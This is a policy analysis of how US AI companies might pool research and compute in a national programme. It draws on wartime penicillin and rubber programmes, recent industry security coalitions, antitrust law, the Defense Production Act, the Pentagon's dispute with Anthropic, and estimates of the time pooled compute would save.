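|---|---|---|
| 1941 | About 0.1 at most | 8,000 |
| 1942 | About 0.5 at most | 22,000 |
| 1943 | 21 | 232,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 763,000 |
| 1945 | 6,800 | 820,000 |

A patient needed about a million units of penicillin, so the 1943 output could treat roughly 21,000 people and the 1945 output nearly 7 million. The rubber plants made almost as much rubber in 1944 as the country had used in 1941. Both programmes took about two years from December 1941 to reach large-scale production, although the basic science already existed.

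### Whether the sharing helped

The effect of sharing is hard to separate from the effects of money, new factories and priority for equipment. A. N. Richards, the head of OSRD's medical committee, later said that exchanging information had greatly increased the productivity of the penicillin companies. He had helped to organise the exchange, so he was not a neutral judge, but the better strains and the corn steep method probably helped every company that received them. In the rubber programme, the agreement ended a patent fight that could have delayed construction, and the common recipe let the government build many similar plants at once.

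Sharing seems to have done much less for invention. The economist Robert Solo, who studied the rubber programme in the 1950s, found that its research produced few important advances, although the government spent roughly $56 million on it between 1943 and 1955. Important later improvements came largely from German work or from companies' private research. Solo blamed the sharing, because a company had to hand its discoveries to its competitors and so had good reason to put its best people on other work. In a 1989 book, the historian Peter Morris gave the programme more credit for steady improvements in quality and for university research on large molecules, but he too found few major inventions.

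This mattered little during the war, because the Army needed tyres rather than new chemistry. For an AI programme, it suggests that compulsory sharing will work better for spreading a method that already works than for finding a new one.

OSRD's malaria programme wanted companies to submit compounds for testing as possible drugs, but the companies did not want competitors to see their most promising ones. As a compromise, the organisers set up categories of information that let a company submit a compound in confidence. More than 100 companies and institutions contributed, and researchers tested over 14,000 compounds in animals. The organisers argued throughout about how much to keep secret. The best new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the war, and soldiers took atabrine, which already existed. But the arrangement persuaded companies to contribute and kept them from unknowingly testing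 the same compounds.

### Who owned the inventions

OSRD needed a second standard patent clause because several companies refused to sign the first. The first, later known as the "short form", let the government decide whether to patent an invention, who would own it and who could use it. The companies were lending their best people, at cost, to work on problems close to their own business, using know-how they had spent years and their own money acquiring. Under the short form, the government could license the result to a competitor and refuse a licence to the company that had invented it.

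After long negotiations, OSRD offered the "long form". Under it, a company had to report every invention but had the first right to patent it. The government got a permanent, free licence to make and use the invention for military and national defence purposes. OSRD had wanted the licence to cover all government uses, but the companies would not agree. If a company chose not to apply for a patent, the government could apply instead, and the company could still use the invention free of charge.

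Nearly all the industrial contractors got the long form. OSRD used the short form for medical research and for big university laboratories where it supplied much of the equipment and staff, such as the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. Many companies in the malaria programme never signed a formal contract, and the short form may have put them off.

An AI programme could easily copy the long form, under which each company would own what its staff invented and the government could use the inventions for the programme's stated purpose. But this would solve only part of the problem, because frontier companies' most valuable knowledge is mostly unpatented. A patent owner can stop others from using an invention even after it is published, but a secret training method loses much of its value as soon as a competitor's engineer understands it, and a contract can't reverse that.

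### Why companies agreed, and whether AI companies would

War and patriotism helped, but the terms also made it fairly safe for companies to share. The participants could all make penicillin or the synthetic rubber GR-S without giving away their main business, because drug companies had many other drugs to sell and tyre makers still competed on tyres. They knew the government would buy the output, and they had settled the main patent questions before the big plants were running.

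The companies could also expect to compete again afterwards. Ordinary American pharmacies began selling penicillin in March 1945, and its manufacturers already owned much of the equipment. The rubber companies had to wait until 1955 for the government to sell its plants, which is why a company joining a temporary programme should want the end date in writing.

Repairing critical software meets these conditions well. Frontier companies use much of the same open-source software, which anyone may inspect and change, and none makes its money by keeping that software insecure. Existing licences usually settle who may use a fix. A government may have to pay for the work, but the companies would keep competing throughout, so they would have little trouble competing afterwards.

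A jointly trained frontier model does not meet the conditions well, because models are the companies' main business rather than one product among many. Even a guaranteed government order might be worth much less than the business a company could lose to a better-informed competitor. The company with the best methods would also risk the most by sharing them, and would learn the least from the others. It might join for national security, or for compute it could not get elsewhere, but a planner shouldn't assume that it will accept the same terms as a company in fourth place.

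### Merging code, data and teams

Engineers can't directly merge two companies' models. The models usually have different numbers of layers and divide text into different pieces, so a weight in one has no matching weight in the other. An easier option is software that sends each task to whichever model does it better, which might take days or weeks to set up and reveals almost nothing about how either company trained its model. Another is to train one model on the other's answers. Getting the full benefit of both companies' methods would probably mean training a new model, which takes months even for one company with everything in place.

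Before that run could start, the merged team would have to choose its chips and software. Google trains on chips of its own design, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's. The code that divides a model among thousands of chips is specific to the type of chip and the network connecting them. AI coding tools could probably translate much of that code quickly, but engineers would still have to test it at full scale, where failures are expensive.

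Sharing data would also take work. A company's contracts with publishers or promises to customers may not allow it to pass material to anyone else. Both companies would already have much of the open web. The more valuable material may be the practice tasks and automatic graders that each company has built for programming or mathematics, and these often depend on its own software.

The benefits of two companies' methods don't always add up. Suppose one company's method cuts the compute needed for a given result by 20%, and another's cuts it by 30%. If the methods are independent, using both leaves 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the original compute, a saving of 44%. If both remove the same inefficiency, the saving may be no more than 30%. The methods might even interfere with each other. Researchers would have to test how they combine in smaller runs. Much of what the researchers needed to know, such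 as which ideas had already failed, might exist only in colleagues' memories or scattered notes.

The most encouraging example of a merger is Google's combination of its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google announced the merger in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December, with the largest following in February 2024. Conditions for this eight-to-ten-month effort were good because the laboratories had belonged to the same parent company since 2014, used the same kind of chips and had a chief executive who could settle arguments. They would have needed much of that time to train a new model anyway, so the merger may have delayed them by only a few months.

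Moving staff to a new employer can take longer to produce results. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI company Inflection and most of its roughly 70 employees. In August 2025, 17 months later, Microsoft's new AI division previewed its first large general model trained entirely in-house. Some of that delay had other causes. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models, and its contract with OpenAI limited what it could build.

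These are only two cases, and neither involved leading companies with different owners. A cautious planner might allow about a year for such a merger to produce its first jointly trained model. Keeping one company's system and adding only a few of the other's methods would be quicker, but one company would in effect have taken over the other's research.

The researchers would also have to agree to stay. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing its chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. California, where many frontier researchers work, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A researcher who spent six months learning another company's methods in a joint laboratory could therefore join that company afterwards or start a new one.

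### What AI rivals already share

AI companies have cooperated much more since 2025, but they have mostly not shared how they build their models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models that summer to find problems their own tests might have missed. Each company learned something about how the other's models behaved without needing to see their weights or training methods.

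AI companies have cooperated most broadly on software security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from donors including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The next month Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. The partners also exchanged information and working practices, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

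So many discoveries left software maintainers with more reports to handle, including duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May that its private security mailing list was almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, saw its security messages rise from about nine a month to roughly 70. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports both cases and counts at least five new coalitions or projects within two months. In July the US government also launched Gold Eagle, a planned clearinghouse for reports of flaws.

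Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June, is the coalition closest to a wartime pool. Its founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, along with banks and security companies. They promised engineers, expertise and money for a shared response team and a single confidential process for reporting software flaws. Fixes go back to each program's maintainers, and Akrites will maintain programs that have none. The announcement does not commit members to sharing their model weights or training methods with one another.

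Akrites was due to start accepting reports in September, about three months after its announcement (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). The computer and chip consortia of the 1980s took much longer to start, although Akrites's founders presumably began negotiating before the announcement. Akrites also had the help of an existing foundation that rivals already trusted.

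It is less clear whether these coalitions will get enough flaws repaired. A similar coalition, Athena, had processed over 20,000 findings by late June but developed just over 2,000 patches, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because some findings were probably duplicates and one patch may fix several flaws. The head of Endor Labs, a security company in Akrites, said that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the confirmed open-source flaws from recent months. His company sells help with this problem, but Anthropic also found that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the slow part. The coalitions could also start to duplicate one another's work. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the group that Nvidia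 started in July.

The PHP emergency tested this kind of cooperation. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work by an OpenAI-led coalition. The security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, and another company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. PHP's own developers led the repairs, while Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the public announcement. The participants had to share details of the flaws and the unfinished fixes, which would have been very useful to an attacker. But OpenAI did not have to explain how it had trained the model.

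### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages and payments secret. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers had made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

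On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to the new post-quantum cryptography standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight companies backed the government's guidance that day in a two-sentence statement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). People then speculated that AI had broken the encryption that banks use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm these fears.

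Anthropic and OpenAI told the government what they had found and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They agreed on a public account, and both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them completely. The companies also haven't said whether they showed each other the mathematics or will separately continue this research, which the NSA had reportedly asked them to pause.

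The companies made the discoveries separately and announced no joint research, so the statement looks more like the early penicillin arrangement than the start of an AI Manhattan Project. In the penicillin arrangement, each company reported to a government committee that could see what all of them were doing. Such a committee is valuable because, if two companies have found the same weakness, only someone who has seen both results can tell them to stop duplicating the work.

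The table sets out what participants in these efforts have shared, according to their public accounts.

| Cooperation | What they shared | What they kept private or did not announce sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, 2025 | Access to public models, and published test results | Weights and training methods |
| Project Glasswing, from April 2026 | Use of Anthropic's model, and working practices | The model's weights and training methods |
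| Akrites, from June 2026 | Engineers, money, a response team and confidential reports of flaws | Members' weights and training methods |
| PHP repair, autumn 2026 | Details of the flaws, fixes and advance protections | How OpenAI trained the model that found a flaw |
| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | Findings with the government, and a common public position | Methods, exact dates and the names of the affected standards |

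If a programme needs more than this, companies could start by sharing information that helps others without revealing a whole training method, such as which safety tests their models failed or which expensive experiments were not worth repeating. As in the malaria programme, a neutral office could receive these reports in confidence and warn a company when it was about to repeat another's mistake. The office would need people who understood frontier training well enough to spot the overlap, and most such people work for the companies. It would probably have to hire some of them for the length of the programme, pay them close to their current salaries, and agree in advance when they could return to a competing company.

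## Finding the legal power to cooperate or compel

Before a company reported its failed experiments to a neutral office, its lawyers would want to know whether doing so was legal. US law lets rivals do more research together than people often assume. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 also lets the government protect some legally riskier agreements and require companies to fill its orders first. But it gives officials much less power over a company's models, and almost none over its researchers.

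### What rivals may do without special permission

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a private lawsuit usually pays three times the damage it caused, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

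The riskiest information for AI companies to exchange would be future prices, salaries, and plans for buying compute or releasing models. Safety test results are much less risky, because they don't help anyone charge more. An agreement to delay a training run is harder to judge, because the companies might call it a precaution but a court might see rivals agreeing to limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies that want to pause together would be wise to get legal protection first.

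Lending staff also creates a legal risk. In 2010 the Justice Department made six technology companies, including Apple and Google, end agreements not to approach one another's employees. Members of a joint laboratory could probably promise not to recruit one another's loaned engineers while the project lasts, but a general agreement not to recruit from one another would be dangerous.

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, partly to reassure consortia such as MCC. The law requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If a venture's members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them can generally recover only actual damages. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, with conditions that favour factories in the United States, and in 2004 to organisations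 that set technical standards. The law does not protect members who exchange information about prices or costs that the research doesn't require, or who agree on how to sell the results. Two AI companies could therefore use the law to train a model together, but not to agree on what to charge for it.

For more certainty, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan in detail, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not grant immunity, since the department can change its mind, and customers, competitors and states can still sue. A reply often takes months, but in March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. That July, the department cleared a plan by six drug companies, including Eli Lilly and Amgen,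 to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, but not about prices.

Software repair has extra protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about threats and flaws for security purposes without breaking antitrust law. The protections expire on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

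### What the Defense Production Act adds

Congress passed the DPA for the Korean War and has since broadened its definition of national defence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains. Presidents have used it for products as varied as missiles and baby formula, so a president could probably use it in a serious software emergency.

Its simplest power is the priority order. An agency puts a rating on a contract, and the supplier has to fill that order before unrated ones if that's necessary to deliver it on time. An order with the top rating, DX, goes ahead of those with the ordinary rating, DO. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a priority order for servers becomes a priority order for chips and cables. Customers whose deliveries are late as a result can't recover damages from a supplier that was obeying the order.

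The allocation power lets the government go further and divide up a scarce supply, for example by telling manufacturers to reserve part of their output. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. Officials rarely use the allocation power, but in April 2020 they used it to keep some masks and gloves in the country.

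The government can also make or guarantee loans, and buy goods or promise to buy them, to expand domestic production. In October 2026 the administration was using these powers to fund energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes funding to increase fuel refining. An AI programme might seek similar funding for power plants or chip factories, but these would take years to build.

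Voluntary agreements are the most useful part of the Act for rivals that want to work together. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparations for it. A Senate-confirmed official must then consult the attorney general and the FTC, wait at least ten days, and get the attorney general's approval to meet the companies. The meeting to develop the agreement is normally open to anyone interested, after at least seven days' public notice.

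The official and the companies write an agreement setting out the general terms. The official certifies that it is necessary, and the attorney general has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government then publishes it. A second document, the plan of action, specifies what particular companies will do and needs the same approvals.

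A company that joins can still face an antitrust lawsuit, but it can defend itself by proving that it was carrying out the agreement or plan. The defence fails if the company acted in order to break antitrust law. Joining is voluntary, and participants don't have to reveal more than they have agreed to.

### How long an agreement took in 2020

On 27 March 2020 President Trump gave the health and homeland security secretaries authority to make voluntary agreements to respond to the pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting on 21 May, and the agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on 17 August. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed on 7 December. The process took more than eight months and ended four days before regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine.

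Some of this delay was probably avoidable. FEMA was dealing with the pandemic at the same time, and the agreement had to suit many different companies and products. A small group of AI companies with a draft agreement prepared in advance could move faster. But officials had strong reasons to hurry in 2020, so a plan that allows two weeks for this procedure isn't realistic.

### Whether the Act is still in force

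The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December. The stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the expiry date back from 30 September. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Act by five years. Congress usually renews the Act, but sometimes does so late. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

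A lapse would mainly affect the government's power to compel companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* says that four sections have no expiry date, including the one on voluntary agreements and the one that protects companies from liability for obeying orders. So rivals could still make an agreement under the Act after 11 December. But *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies could not sign new contracts with priority ratings. The firm thinks agencies could arguably keep placing rated orders under flexible contracts they had already signed. An agency that expects to need compute in an emergency could sign such a contract now and decide the amount later.

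Funding is a more immediate problem. With limited exceptions, agencies can't use money from the stopgap law to start an activity that had no funding in fiscal 2026, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* notes that the Pentagon can't start new production either. If Congress only extended these terms, a new AI programme would have to fit within an already funded activity or get a separate appropriation, however strong its other legal powers were.

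### What the government can order

Hardware is the easiest thing to order. For instance, an agency can move ahead of other customers by putting a rating on an order for Nvidia chips. It has less control over the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced chips, because the Act does not bind foreign manufacturers.

Computing time should also qualify, because the Act covers services as well as goods, and cloud companies already sell it. But there is no clear precedent for taking over a large part of a data centre, and doing so would displace other customers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so a priority order to a cloud provider might take compute from the companies whose help the government wanted.

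Compelling a company to provide a model would be harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if it doesn't perform the service requested or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. An agency could probably demand early access to a model that the company already sells. It would have a weaker case for ordering the company to train a new model, or to retrain an old one so that it no longer refused certain tasks. The company might also argue that the government was forcing it to speak, since some courts have treated computer code as protected speech.

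The Act gives officials a way to obtain information. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order to require companies to report on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra would exceed that threshold about ninefold, by Epoch AI's estimate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Requiring a company to report to the government is much easier to justify than making it teach its methods to a competitor. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government might have to pay for disclosing them.

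The government can't use the Act to make researchers stay. The priority power excludes employment contracts, and the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude would be another obstacle.

| What officials want | Could they order it under the Act? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, from a US seller | Much of the manufacturing is abroad |
| Computing time | Probably, from a company that rents it out | No clear precedent at this scale |
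| An existing model on normal terms | Probably | The company can insist on those terms |
| The same model without its usage limits | Disputed | The company may never have offered it that way |
| A new or retrained model | Doubtful, unless the company sells that service | The right to reject the order, and possible free-speech claims |
| Training methods, for a competitor | Very doubtful | Trade secrets can be property |
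| Researchers' continued work | No | The Act excludes employment contracts |

These answers are informed guesses, except for chips and researchers. In early 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing one of them.

### The Pentagon's warning to Anthropic

The dispute was over two limits in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Defence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

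On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. The department might instead use the DPA to designate the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the threatened steps unprecedented and likely to lead to a huge legal fight.

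The Pentagon might not have needed to order any retraining. The court found that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. The central question would have been whether a priority order can override a seller's terms. The Pentagon could have argued that it was already a customer and that the Act covers services it needs for defence. Anthropic could have replied that it had never sold Claude to the military without those two limits, so they were part of its regular terms.

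The Pentagon could have tried the allocation power instead, but it might have had to show that Claude was scarce and essential. Hegseth had made this harder at the meeting by saying the department had many other vendors to choose from.

No court decided these questions, because the administration excluded Anthropic instead. The company refused the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the designations rested on different laws.

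On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused one of the procurement laws. The judge treated the DPA warning as evidence against the government, because officials had proposed calling Anthropic essential only days before calling it a threat. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

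A week later a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law on 25 September. The vote was two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

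Anthropic did not give way after the warning, and the litigation was still unresolved seven months later. A company facing a foreign attack might be more cooperative than one arguing over weapons and surveillance. But a crash programme should not count on winning such a case before its deadline. The judges disagreed, so the government's chances under the DPA are as uncertain as before.

### Wartime powers and the steel mills

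Officials had much stronger powers in the 1940s. By mid-1942 they could allocate materials, requisition equipment, order a factory to do war work and take it over if the owner refused. Congress also let the head of the War Production Board protect competing companies from antitrust suits by certifying that their cooperation was necessary for the war, a much simpler procedure than today's voluntary agreement. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after he defied the government in a labour dispute. From 1943 officials also restricted job changes in essential industries, though the turnover at Hanford suggests that many workers found a way to leave.

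The original DPA kept several of these powers, but Taxpayers for Common Sense note that Congress let the titles on requisitioning property, controlling wages and prices, and settling labour disputes expire in 1953. Roosevelt's precedent alone would not give a president those powers today.

President Truman exceeded his legal power to compel industry during the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman said that a strike would endanger troops, and he relied on his general powers as president rather than on a particular statute. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents take over businesses to deal with strikes and had decided not to.

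Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case has become the usual guide to presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI company without a statute would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress deliberately let the DPA's requisition power expire.

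The president could try an old law, the Selective Service Act. One section still allows the government to order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and to take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. The government has to pay fair compensation. The section applies much more easily to a chip factory than to an AI laboratory.

### From a presidential finding to a shared computing job

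Suppose two AI companies and a cloud provider want to search critical programs for flaws. They plan to run both companies' unreleased models on the same block of chips, and to decide together which paying customers lose access. That decision could look like rivals restricting supply, so their lawyers want the protection of a voluntary agreement.

The table compares a fast case with the pace of 2020. In the fast case, only the 10-day and seven-day waits in the second row come from the legal procedure, and the other figures are rough estimates. Both columns assume that money is available and that engineers prepare the chips while the lawyers work.

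| Step | Fast case (days) | At the 2020 pace (days) |
|---|---|---|
| President makes the finding and gives an official authority | 0 | 0 |
| Official consults the competition agencies, gives notice and holds the meeting | 17 | 55 |
| Participants write the agreement, and the government approves and publishes it | 21 | 88 |
| **Participants write the plan of action, and the government approves it (slowest legal step)** | **28** | **112** |
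| Companies load their models and start the first job | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 73 | 262 |

The plan of action is likely to be the slowest step even in the fast case. Companies can copy most of a general agreement from an earlier one, but the plan has to specify which companies give up which chips, what each company may see and how they will treat displaced customers. Competition officials would want to examine these details.

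The government could do much of this before an emergency. On 11 June 2026 President Trump sent Hegseth a DPA finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The wording matches the first condition for a voluntary agreement, but the finding concerned munitions and supply chains, so an AI programme would probably need its own. For decades the Maritime Administration has kept standing agreements with shipping companies, which commit to provide ships in a war. If the government had a similar agreement for compute, only the plan of action would need finishing in an emergency, and the companies could draft most of that in advance too.

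They might also avoid the procedure. If the government alone decided how much compute to buy and which companies' models to run on it, the companies would have much less to agree among themselves. An ordinary contract with a priority rating could then be enough, at least while the Act remained in force. For joint research that didn't involve dividing up customers or compute, the companies could sign an agreement, start work and notify the competition agencies within the 90 days the 1984 law allows. That would be the quickest lawful way to begin. Meanwhile, they could pursue a voluntary agreement for anything riskier.

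## Estimating how much time pooled computing would save

A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would take from about ten weeks to nearly nine months. If the companies stopped work to wait for it, pooling their compute would have to save more time than the wait for the programme to finish any sooner. On plausible figures, pooling chips saves months rather than years, so a slow start could cancel the entire saving.

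### What public money would add

Berg and Ho, in an analysis for Epoch AI called *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), put the bomb project's peak share of US GDP, about 0.4%, at roughly $122 billion in today's economy. They put NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo programme at 0.8%, or $244 billion. (Chessen and Martell give 0.4% for both programmes, perhaps because they average Apollo over all its years.)

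*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is about 2.4% of the GDP figure Berg and Ho used, or six times the bomb project's share. Some of the money goes to warehouses, ordinary servers and sites abroad, but half the total would still be three times the bomb project's share.

An extra $122 billion would raise these companies' spending by about a sixth. If it were spread across the industry, much of it would probably just bid up the price of chips the companies already want, an effect Berg and Ho left out. If it all went to one project, it would be about three times what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. That project could grow very quickly, largely by taking chips other buyers would have had.

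Delays in getting data centre capacity can hold companies back even when they have the money. In October Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data centre capacity. Federal funding would be of little use to a company that can't spend its own budget on time.

That could change if private money runs short. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that the largest cloud companies will put nearly all the cash their businesses generate this year into capital spending. A London research firm projects a $600 billion gap as these companies commit to more spending. If lenders became nervous, federal loans or advance orders could keep construction going. That would help, but it would prevent a slowdown rather than speed up progress.

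### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could complete a training run as large as 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest known run when they wrote in July 2025. They were neither recommending nor predicting such a project. They assumed that the government would start it, combine private companies' compute, and spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

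The estimate rests on two calculations. The first assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. It also assumes a 100-day run in which the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, using a less precise form of arithmetic that doubles that maximum. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second calculation extrapolates from the chip maker Nvidia's sales to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and results in about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure lies between the two results.

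Berg and Ho expected the run to need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. They thought the government could supply enough electricity if it gave the project priority, because companies were already planning 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants for 2027.

The power estimate, about 270 watts for each H100-equivalent, looks too low. According to Epoch AI, the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or nearly 1,600 watts each. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need more than 40 GW. Newer chips do more work per watt, but even chips three times as efficient as New Carlisle's would need about 14 GW, well beyond the capacity of the new gas plants. Berg and Ho also suggested using the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby plants, but the Act no longer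 authorises requisitioning.

Nobody launched the project, so the forecast remains untested. Spending has exceeded Berg and Ho's projection, which averaged about $230 billion a year for AI hardware in the United States. The four companies' capital budgets are now about three times that, though they also cover buildings. The largest known training runs have grown much more slowly. Grok 3, from early 2025, used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ some 19 months later. That is growth of about 1.7-fold a year, compared with the 4.3-fold a year that Our World in Data gives for notable models since 2010.

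A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would still be more than 200 times the size of Astra's. A single company would reach that size around 2030 if growth returned to the long-run trend, or about 2036 at the recent pace. The newest models often have no compute estimate, so a company may already have done a larger run than Astra's. But it seems likely that companies have been using most of their new chips for other things, such as serving customers, running experiments and later stages of training. The best reason to think pooling would help is that a national project could redirect some of those chips to one run.

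Berg and Ho also considered pooling without extra money or power. They estimated that putting the country's AI compute under one organisation would multiply the largest project's share by four or five and bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

### A formula for the time saved

Suppose that a company's usable compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that pooling multiplies it at once by *k*. Without pooling, the company would reach the same amount after *t* years, when *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *k*. Taking logarithms gives

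*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

With the illustrative values *k* = 3 and *g* = 4.6, the lead is 1.10 / 1.53 ≈ 0.72 years, or nearly nine months. The gain happens once, so if the pooled project then grows at the same rate as the company would have, its lead stays the same.

The estimate depends heavily on *g*. The figure of 4.6 comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which measures how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents. That suits a programme that mainly runs existing models. Raw computing capacity, a better guide for training, grew only 2.6-fold in the same year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the average growth of raw capacity since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. Pooling saves more time when growth is slower, because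 a company would take longer to catch up with the pooled project.

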